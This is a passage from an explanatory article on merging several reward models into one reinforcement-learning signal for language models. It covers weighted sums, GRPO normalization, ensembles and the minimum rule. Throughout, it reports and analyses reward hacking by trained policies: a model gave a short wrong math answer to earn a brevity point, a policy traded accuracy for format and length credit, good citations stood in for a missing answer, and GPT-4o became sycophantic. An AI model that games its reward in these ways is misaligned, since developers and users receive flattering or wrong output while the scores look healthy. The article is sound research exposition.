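# Combining several reward models into one training signal, and how policies exploit the weakest one

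## What are reward heads, and what does it mean for a policy to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, an evaluator scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The evaluator may be a second neural network that predicts which response people would prefer, or an ordinary program that compares the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution. Developers often use several evaluators at once because they want responses to be, for example, both correct and readable. Training requires a single number for each response, so developers must also choose a *combination rule*, the function or procedure that turns the scores into one. The rule matters because training raises the combined number in whatever way is easiest, which may be to inflate one score while the others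 stop improving.

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A *head* is any evaluator that scores a response. Each head only approximates *true quality*, which is what the designers want. Nobody can measure true quality directly, so experimenters use substitutes such as human ratings or held-out tests.

### How a score trains a policy

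Most learned heads start from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the PRISM dataset. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer. Correctness, caution and fullness may all have contributed, but the label doesn't show which of them decided the preference.

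A *reward model* turns many thousands of such labels into a scoring function. Its builders take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a small layer that outputs one number. The word "head" comes from that small layer; in the wider sense it also covers separate networks and programmed checks. To fit the scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response *y* to response *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores:

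P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(*y*) − r(*y′*)))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predictions, and the zero point of a learned head is arbitrary. This is harmless with one head, but with two, comparing a response's tone score to its accuracy score is meaningless until both heads are on a common scale.

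The next step is to train the policy to earn high scores. Left to itself, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from the model it started as and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. So developers subtract a charge for drifting, the *KL penalty*, and maximize

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the price. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: it multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, and the head scores them 1 and 0. With τ = 1 the first response ends up with 73% of the probability. With τ = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. A cheap penalty thus lets the policy follow the head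 almost completely, whether or not the head is right.

Early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to approach this optimum. PPO samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy, clipping each adjustment to limit how much the policy changes in one step. It also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, so that it can measure whether a response did better than expected. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory and compute.

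GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) doesn't use the value model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, and DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula. For each question, the policy writes a group of responses (16 for R1). The algorithm takes each response's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If half the group earns 1 and half earns 0, the two halves get advantages of about +1 and −1.

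Dividing by the standard deviation discards the absolute size of the differences between scores, and this side effect recurs whenever several heads are used. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct responses in which one scores lower than the other seven on a secondary head. Its standardized score is −2.47 whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.01.

The two algorithms also differ in how they apply the KL penalty. PPO usually applies it to each token as part of the reward, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, may implicitly penalize long responses. GRPO adds it to the training objective as a separate term. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent drift but let the policy move further from the starting model over time.

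### Past the peak: overoptimization

The standard picture of what happens when training keeps raising an imperfect head's score comes from a 2022 experiment on models of the GPT-3 generation, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton). Paying people to judge true quality throughout training would have cost too much, so the experimenters used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The experimenters kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

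They then optimized a policy against a proxy using either PPO or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In both cases they also recorded the gold score, which the policy never trained on. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to this. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score is

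gain = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α stands for the early benefit of optimizing and β for the damage that overtakes it. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy is at its best at *d* = 5, with a gain of 2.5, and at *d* = 10 it is no better than the model it started from. For PPO the fitted curve is *d*(α − β log *d*), which falls away more slowly. The team fixed the best-of-*n* formula on data up to *n* = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, so the agreement they found was a prediction and not a fit after the fact.

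Training past the peak is *overoptimization*, and the head's own score at the peak is its *proxy point*. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on more comparisons also did better, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly improved on chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same distance.

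One likely mechanism is answer length. If the longer answer is better in every training comparison, a reward model will learn that longer is better. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer adds anything. In other experiments, the team had seen policies produce very long answers even where a short one would have been preferable.

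The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model. In the PPO runs, it raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

The gold model was itself a network, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend. The experiment also had only one reward head, so it could not show which of several heads a policy would exploit first.

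### When the failure counts as reward hacking

A stricter vocabulary comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They take two reward functions, which one may think of as the proxy and the true reward, and call the pair *hackable* if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite ways. In symbols, with J₁ and J₂ as the average total reward under each function, the pair is hackable if some policies π and π′ satisfy

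J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns it 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms earns it 0, but the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2. Because the two rankings conflict, the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the robot is rewarded for both the attic and the bedroom, its reward never ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from the owner's values, so the pair is unhackable. Small changes in the rooms' values can also make a pair hackable. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the kitchen alone is then worth more than cleaning the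 other two rooms but earns less reward.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all policies, including those that act at random with fixed probabilities. They prove that two reward functions are unhackable over this set only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Combining imperfect heads into one fixed reward function produces another proxy, so the theorem applies to it too, and no formula for merging the scores can rule out hacking altogether. But the theorem covers only what could happen, not how likely training is to find a bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative.

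*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a looser test. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and optimizing that proxy counts as reward hacking only when it leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieved. On the invented curve above, a policy between *d* = 5 and *d* = 10 is getting worse while its score improves, but it still beats its starting point, so it would not count as reward hacking under this test. The part of the curve just past the peak already matters for training against several heads, so here *reward hacking* means raising the training signal while true quality falls. A policy *exploits* a head when it does this by inflating that head's score.

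### Why developers add more heads

One reason is that a single head leaves out much of what the designers want. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to avoid false statements in long answers. In early runs with a reward for factual grounding alone, one model's responses became sharply shorter within a few steps, since the safest way to avoid an unsupported sentence is to write fewer sentences. In a second model, the same reward raised grounding accuracy faster than any of the alternatives, while coverage of what the prompt asked for stayed at or below the level of the untrained model. The head scored the short answers correctly for grounding, but the designers also wanted coverage, which it didn't measure.

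Another factuality project, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), added three heads, each to prevent a specific problem. A general reward model keeps the prose from degenerating. The developers used it because they trained directly from a base model and judged a standard KL penalty inapplicable. A format check gives 0 for a valid layout and −1 for an invalid one. A length penalty falls from 0 to −1 as the answer approaches its maximum length.

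The R1 pipeline is the best documented of the large ones. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first model, R1-Zero, whose reward weighted accuracy and format equally. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a language head that measures the share of words in the target language. This head slightly lowered performance in tests, but DeepSeek kept it for readability. For general prompts, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness head on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety head on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belongs to one of the two sets and gets only the matching score, so training never trades helpfulness against safety on the same response.

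DeepSeek trusted some of these heads more than others. It kept neural reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. This shorter exposure limits the damage while the formula for combining the rewards remains a plain sum.

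By 2026, some training runs mixed several families of tasks. Leng and colleagues, for example, train one model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Each task has a *primary head* for its main goal, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes, and one or more *auxiliary heads* for secondary properties. A length head, for instance, gives the full score up to a reference length and zero at twice that length. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek instead trained specialist models, each with the reward signals of its own domain, and replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation, in which a single model learns to imitate the specialists. This avoids merging the rewards of all domains in one run, though the specialists still trained with length penalties alongside their main rewards.

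*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that each extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning eager to please and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once, the whole effect can't be attributed to the new signal. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

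### Two meanings of "several heads", and two of "weakest"

"Several heads" can describe two situations that need different treatment. In an *ensemble*, several heads predict the same thing. If three heads estimate the correctness of one answer at 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, at least one of them is wrong, and their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty. DeepSeek used this idea on a small scale when it prepared data for its helpfulness head. It had another model judge each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order, and averaged the verdicts. Averaging removes much of the effect of response order, but not errors that the judge makes every time.

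Heads that score different qualities can disagree without either being wrong. An answer that gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone, for example, may be correct but rude. Such disagreement can also grow during training. Leng and colleagues measured the share of an auxiliary head's standardized signal that conflicted with the primary head's ranking of the same responses, and on the writing task it rose to more than half.

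"Weakest" is ambiguous too. It can mean the head that gives a response its lowest score, or the head that is least reliable as a measure of true quality. The *minimum rule* uses the lowest score from any head as the training signal, so it selects the weakest head in the first sense. A policy exploits the weakest head in the second sense, and an exploited head tends to give a high score.

Heads also differ in how fast a policy can satisfy them. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, the rewards for format and tool use levelled off within the first 100 steps, while the reward for avoiding hallucination climbed slowly through most of the run. A quick gain is not by itself evidence of exploitation, because section headings and length limits are easy to get right. Exploitation becomes a risk when a head rewards a feature that is easy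 to produce and only tends to accompany quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give verbosity, sycophancy and inflated politeness as examples, and argue that optimization favours them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

We can compare the rules using an invented example in which a user asks a question and the policy can give one of three answers. An accuracy head and a tone head each score every answer on the same scale, where higher is better and scores can exceed 1.

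| Answer | Character | Accuracy score | Tone score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sound and polite | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | flattering and wrong | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C | correct and blunt | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The designers want answer A. Accuracy is the primary head and tone the auxiliary one. The tone head is less reliable because it was trained on comparisons in which courteous answers tended to win, and it scores flattery even higher than courtesy. The "weakest" head can mean either the one that gives the lowest score or the least reliable one. In answer B, accuracy gives the lowest score, 0.2, but the policy has exploited the less reliable tone head, which gives 1.4. In answer C, the tone head is weakest in both senses, and its score of 0.3 isn't enough to tell whether the answer is rude or the head has failed to reward plain speech.

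## Why does a weighted sum let an easy head pull the others down?

The usual combination rule is the *weighted sum*. If K heads give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the training signal is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Developers choose the weights w₁ to w_K and normally keep them fixed throughout training. The sum combines several goals into one reward, so any standard training algorithm can use it. The arbitrary zero point of a learned head doesn't affect how responses compare, because adding 5 to every tone score changes every response's total by the same amount. The scale still matters, since multiplying all tone scores by ten has the same effect as making the tone weight ten times larger.

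The main weakness of the sum is *compensation*, where a high score from one head makes up for a low score from another. With a weight of 1 on both the accuracy head and the tone head, the sound and polite answer A totals 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, the flattering and wrong answer B totals 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6, and the correct and blunt answer C totals 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. B scores highest, because compared with A it loses 0.5 points of accuracy but gains 0.8 points of tone.

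A KL penalty weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty's weight, τ, is 0.1. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives B about 94% of the probability. If the starting model instead gives A 90% and the other two 5% each, B still gets 52%.

### Answers that no weight can select

Since the designers care more about accuracy, they might give it a larger weight. B leads A by 0.8 in tone and trails it by 0.5 in accuracy, so A beats B only if the accuracy weight is more than 1.6 times the tone weight. But A leads C by 0.3 in tone and trails it by 0.2 in accuracy, so A beats C only if the accuracy weight is less than 1.5 times the tone weight. No weights meet both conditions, so a weighted sum can't rank A above both B and C.

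The result is the same if accuracy gets a weight *w* and tone gets 1 − *w*. Answer A then scores 0.6 + 0.1*w*, B scores 1.4 − 1.2*w*, and C scores 0.3 + 0.6*w*. B beats A whenever *w* is below about 0.615, and C beats A whenever *w* is above 0.6, so A never scores highest.

| Weight on accuracy | A (sound and polite) | B (flattering and wrong) | C (correct and blunt) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
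| 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.800 | 0.600 | B |
| 0.61 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.666 | B |
| 0.70 | 0.670 | 0.560 | 0.720 | C |

As the weight on accuracy rises, the winner changes from B straight to C.

If each answer is a point on a plot, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and tone on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximizing the sum selects the last point this line touches as it slides outwards. A lies just below the line that joins B and C, because that line passes through a tone of 0.614 at an accuracy of 0.7, where A has only 0.6. The sliding line therefore always reaches B or C after A, so no choice of weights selects A. If A's tone score were 0.62, A would lie above the line that joins B and C, but only accuracy weights between about 0.609 and 0.615 would select it.

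A is still a reasonable choice, because no other answer beats it on both heads. Options with this property make up the *Pareto front*. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) showed that scalarisation, which means merging several objectives into one number, has fundamental limitations as a way of finding policies on this front. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) reports that weighted sums cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. A concave region is a part of the front that lies below a straight line between two other points on it, as A does.

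The word "deterministic" matters because a policy that mixes answers can score slightly better on average than one that always gives A. A policy that gives answer B two times in seven and answer C five times in seven has an average accuracy of 0.7 and an average tone of 0.614. But each user gets a single answer, not the average, and two users in seven get flattery and a wrong answer. A training signal built from average scores can't capture that difference.

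In 2008, Vamplew and colleagues argued for systems that produce a set of solutions along the front, so that someone can choose among them afterwards. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025), which compares algorithms in discrete environments, still describes scalarisation functions as often struggling to approximate the front accurately.

Some non-linear rules can select A. Multiplying the two scores gives A 0.42, B 0.28 and C 0.27. Kim and Seo (2024) used a product of this kind in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, where they trained models with PPO, using simple programmed features as the reward, and checked the results against a gold reward model. When they rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell while the length score kept rising. When they multiplied length by a repetition score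 and a measure of relevance to the question, the gold score rose reliably. They also report that multiplying the features worked better than adding them.

However, a product needs scores with a meaningful zero, which learned heads don't have. Adding 5 to every score changes the products to 31.9 for A, 33.3 for B and 31.3 for C, so B wins again. A product also allows compensation unless one score is zero, since doubling the length score offsets halving the relevance score.

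### Why training favours the easier head

In the example so far, the policy only chooses among three finished answers with known scores. In training, it must find good responses by sampling, and some points are much easier to earn than others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of this difference in difficulty.

One of their training prompts asks for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. A small model they trained only for correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. They trained another copy on the sum of correctness and brevity, with a brevity point for any response under 200 tokens. That copy gave only a final answer, 1, in 8 tokens. The answer was wrong but earned the brevity point.

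To analyse such cases, Li and colleagues use a simplified model with one prompt and two heads, each of which gives 0 or 1. The primary head might check correctness and the auxiliary head brevity. The policy has three possible actions:

- The *auxiliary action*, such as a bare guess, always earns the auxiliary point. With probability η (eta) it earns the primary point too.
- The *primary action*, such as a full attempt at the problem, earns both points with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary point alone with probability ρ (rho) and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.
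- The *null action* earns nothing.

η measures how compatible the two goals are, and ρ measures how often a serious attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both points.

Let f(p, a) be the training signal for a primary score p and an auxiliary score a. The theorem assumes that f is *symmetric*, meaning its value stays the same when the two scores are swapped. A correct but long answer then gets the same signal as a brief but wrong one. The signal must also be higher for one point than for none, and at least as high for both points as for one. An equal-weight sum meets these conditions. The minimum rule doesn't, because it gives the same signal for one point as for none.

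The two actions earn both points equally often, so only the remaining cases separate them. Those cases have probability 1 − η. In them the auxiliary action is certain of one point, while the primary action gets one point with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. The difference in expected reward is therefore

auxiliary action − primary action = (1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

With an equal-weight sum, the auxiliary action has a higher average reward than the primary action whenever η and ρ are both below 1. For example, when η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the auxiliary action averages 1.10 and the primary action 1.01. The primary action is correct 91% of the time and the auxiliary action only 10%, but the auxiliary action averages slightly more because it always receives some reward.

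Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that GRPO's average update then drives the probability of the auxiliary action to 1, whatever policy training starts from. The proof starts from the fact that raising one response's reward, while the rest of the group stays the same, never lowers that response's advantage. Suppose a single random draw decides whether a response earns both points, whichever action it takes. If the draw succeeds, the two actions earn the same. If it fails, the auxiliary action earns one point and the primary action earns one or none. The auxiliary action never earns less and sometimes earns more, so its average advantage is higher at every stage of training.

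The rest of the proof uses the fact that the advantages in a group add up to zero. The null action has the lowest average advantage, so its probability falls relative to the auxiliary action's at every step, and the null action eventually disappears. The two remaining advantages average zero, so the higher one must be positive and the lower one negative. Training then moves probability from the primary action to the auxiliary one until the primary action disappears too.

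Training can look healthy at first because an action's average update also depends on how often the policy takes it. A common action can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one that earns more. Li and colleagues computed how the policy changes for groups of eight responses with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, starting from a policy that took the null action 50% of the time, the auxiliary action 5% and the primary action 45%. The primary action became more common at first, but the auxiliary action later overtook it and had 99% of the probability after about 10,000 updates.

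For this calculation they assumed a true reward of 0.9 times the primary score plus 0.1 times the auxiliary score. The auxiliary action is then worth

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19

and the primary action is worth

0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.83

The true reward rose while the primary action was becoming more common, then fell towards 0.19, although a policy with a true reward of 0.83 was available throughout. The curve has the same shape as in the overoptimization experiments with a single imperfect head, even though neither head in this model makes a mistake.

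Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers want. If the true reward gives the primary head a weight *w*_P and the auxiliary head a smaller weight *w*_A, the primary action is better by (1 − η)(ρ*w*_P − *w*_A). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this difference is positive only when ρ is above about 0.11. So on a problem the policy almost never solves, a short wrong answer is the better choice under this true reward. If the designers value only the primary head, the outcome is a failure whenever ρ is above zero.

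The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It concerns two heads with yes-or-no scores and a policy that adjusts the probabilities of three actions directly, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all prompts. Each update is the average over all possible groups, so it has no sampling noise. The analysis leaves out the KL penalty and PPO-style clipping, and it assumes that the auxiliary point is always available. If ρ equals 1, so that the primary action always earns a reward, the gap vanishes and whichever of the two actions is more common at the start wins.

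The theorem establishes the eventual outcome but not how long it takes. For example, when η is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, a policy that starts with 1% probability on the auxiliary action and 19% on the primary one needs about a million updates to put 99% on the auxiliary action. Training could stop long before that, so the result is best read as showing which way training pushes a policy when two heads count equally and one is easier to satisfy.

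### Why a small weight may not protect

Under GRPO, reducing brevity's weight from equal to only 0.1 can still fail to prioritize correctness, because the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

Take a hard problem on which none of eight responses is correct and one is brief. With a brevity weight of *v*, the rewards are seven zeros and one *v*. The mean is *v*/8 and the standard deviation is *v*√7/8, so the brief response has an advantage of

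(*v* − *v*/8) / (*v*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The weight cancels. The brief wrong answer gets the same push whether brevity is worth 0.1 or 1. In general, if K of *n* responses earn the higher of two rewards, each of them has an advantage of √((*n* − K)/K). (The figure of 2.47 that Leng and colleagues give for one odd response in eight corresponds to a standard deviation computed with *n* − 1 in place of *n*.)

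The small weight on brevity works as intended when the group contains a correct response. Suppose correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the group has one correct long answer, one brief wrong answer and six answers that score zero. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.63 and the brief wrong one has −0.08, so training makes brief guessing slightly less likely.

So the protection depends on how often the policy solves the problem. If it succeeds half the time, only 0.4% of groups of eight lack a correct answer. That share rises to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to 92% at 1%. On the hardest problems, the choice of weight hardly matters because most groups contain no correct answer for the primary head to reward.

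The table below gives the largest safe auxiliary weight in Li and colleagues' simplified model, as a fraction of the primary weight. They calculated it for groups of eight with η set to zero, so no response could earn both points. The column without division covers variants that subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its spread.

| ρ, success rate of the primary action | Without division | GRPO, policy starts 85% primary, 5% auxiliary | GRPO, policy starts 10% primary, 60% auxiliary |
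|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means the auxiliary action won at every weight tested, down to a thousandth of the primary weight.

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the auxiliary weight must be less than ρ times the primary weight, because the auxiliary action gets its small reward every time and the primary action gets its large one only a fraction ρ of the time. Division makes GRPO safer than this on easy problems and more dangerous on hard ones. If seven responses are correct and one is brief but wrong, the brief one has an advantage of −2.65 however slightly its reward falls below the others, so the normalization favours correctness. If no response is correct, the same normalization favours brevity.

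Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, but a single weight applies to all of them. In the model, the safe weight shrinks to zero once the set includes problems that the policy rarely solves. Li and colleagues calculated these thresholds numerically and don't present them as a theorem. Their language-model runs partly agree with this result, since smaller weights delayed the collapse of correctness but didn't reliably prevent it.

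GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes small weights ineffective, but removing it does not fix equal weights, because the easier action still has a higher expected reward. The proof of Theorem 1 also works for Dr.GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean.

Another method, MO-GRPO, standardizes each head separately within the group and then adds the results. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it, because a response's advantage no longer depends only on its combined reward. In the simulation with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO still ended at the auxiliary action, and reached it sooner than GRPO (about 7,200 updates against 10,200). One reason is that standardizing a head by itself magnifies a success that few responses in the group share. When Li and colleagues raised η to 0.2 and kept the same starting policy, MO-GRPO stayed with the primary action while GRPO still moved away from it. Separate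 standardization can therefore help when the goals are compatible enough, but the outcome then depends on the policy's starting point.

### A run in which every head was valid

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, observed a similar failure while training on mathematics problems with GRPO. They used three heads, each with a weight of 1. The accuracy head gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The format head gave 1 if the response consisted of a marked reasoning section followed by a marked answer. The length head gave full credit up to 2,800 tokens, falling to zero at the maximum length of 3,000. A perfect response therefore scored 3.

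Between steps 35 and 40 of the diagnostic run, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the total shows that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Because the total was a plain sum, the 0.696 points gained on these two auxiliary heads far outweighed the 0.168 points lost on accuracy.

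Responses also became much shorter, even though the length head gives no extra reward for going below 2,800 tokens. The likely reason is that two heads penalize running into the token limit, which in effect gives it double weight even though the nominal weights are equal. A long chain of reasoning that hits the limit before the policy has closed the required sections loses both the format point and the length credit, while a short wrong answer loses only the accuracy point.

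Yuan and colleagues trace the failure to two steps, the first of which they call *profile aliasing*. A response's profile is its list of scores, here in the order accuracy, format, length. The profiles (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) describe different responses, but each adds up to 1. The policy update depends only on the total, so it treats a correct answer in the wrong format the same as a wrong answer in the right format.

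They call the second step *shortcut lock-in*. The policy learns format and length quickly because almost any response can satisfy them, so responses with the profile (0, 1, 1) soon dominate the groups. Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group have this profile, for a total reward of 2. If the eighth is correct and within the length limit but badly formatted, its total is also 2, and every advantage in the group is zero. If the eighth is correct but breaks both the format and length rules, its total is 1 and its advantage is −2.65, so training discourages the only correct answer in the group. A correct answer can earn a positive advantage only if it also meets at least most of the auxiliary requirements.

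Such answers also become rarer as the shortcut spreads. If every problem were equally hard, an accuracy of 0.258 would leave about 9% of groups of eight without a correct answer, and an accuracy of 0.090 would leave about 47%. The true shares are higher because problems differ in difficulty. When all eight responses share the shortcut profile, their rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the group. The correct response that the designers want, with the profile (1, 1, 1), still earns the highest total, 3. Recovery is hard because the policy seldom samples the responses that would lead it there.

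The damage persisted in the final models. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three sets of competition-style problems, and its average accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after training on the equal-weight sum. The average of all three scores, including accuracy, rose from 46.0 to 75.4 out of 100, so a developer who watched only the combined score would have thought the training had succeeded. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each of the other heads raised final accuracy to 45.9%, still ten points below the model before training.

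Other results in the same work show that the sum doesn't always do harm. The same equal-weight training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's average accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%. In open-ended conversation, the heads' scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated, and the plain sum improved all three. If most changes that raise one score also raise the others, the policy has little to gain by raising one at the expense of another.

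The training algorithm also affects how much accuracy falls. With the same heads and equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended at 54.3% accuracy under PPO, 37.5% under GRPO, and 52.5% under GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each head before combining them. None of these runs beat the untrained model. The PPO run also learned much less about format, and its slower progress on the easy heads may be why it lost less accuracy. Yuan and colleagues generally report single training runs, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the 18-point drop under GRPO is less likely to be.

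The failure can also occur when the heads measure factual content. In a question-answering task with sources, where the heads scored correctness and citation quality, good citations made up for a missing answer. One retrieved passage contained the correct answer, the name Rob Davies. The model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

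These failures can all happen even when each head scores every response accurately. In the mathematics run, the wrong answers really were well formatted and short enough, but the designers wanted those qualities mainly in correct answers. A sum with fixed positive weights can't express that condition, because it adds the same amount for good formatting whether or not the answer is right.

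## Does taking the lowest score help when every head predicts the same thing?

In the mathematics run, the heads measured different qualities and each was accurate. The heads of an ensemble all predict the same thing, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. Developers can't tell which, but they can choose a combination rule that lowers the scores of responses on which the heads disagree. The minimum rule is the simplest of these.

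Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble of *k* heads:

- The *mean* is (r₁ + … + r_k)/*k*.
- The *minimum* is the lowest of r₁ to r_k. The team calls it worst-case optimization.
- The *variance penalty* is the mean minus λ times the variance of the *k* scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement. The team calls it uncertainty-weighted optimization.

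Suppose ten heads score two answers, one sound and one padded. All ten give the sound answer a score of 1. Eight wrongly give the padded answer a higher score of 2, and the other two give it −1.

| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 1.4 | −1 | 1.44 | 0.68 |

The mean ranks the padded answer higher because eight inflated scores outweigh two accurate ones. The minimum ranks the sound answer higher, and so does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.28. If nine heads overrate the padded answer, its mean rises to 1.7 and its variance falls to 0.81, so with λ = 0.5 it scores about 1.3 and ranks first under the variance penalty. The minimum still ranks it below the sound answer because one head scores it accurately.

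Taking the minimum also allows one head's error to give a good answer a low score. If nine heads correctly give an excellent answer 2 and one wrongly gives it −1, its scores are the same as those of the padded answer that nine heads overrate, so both answers get −1. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's caution can reduce performance.

Taking the minimum also requires the heads to share a zero point. Otherwise, the head whose scores are lowest overall could supply the minimum every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

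### The first tests on language models

Coste and colleagues reused the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues with open models, all far smaller than those now in use. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model, a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The team trained five proxy heads on these labels, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. Human annotators often disagree, so in a second version the team flipped 25% of the labels. The five heads started from the same pretrained network, saw the same data and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples.

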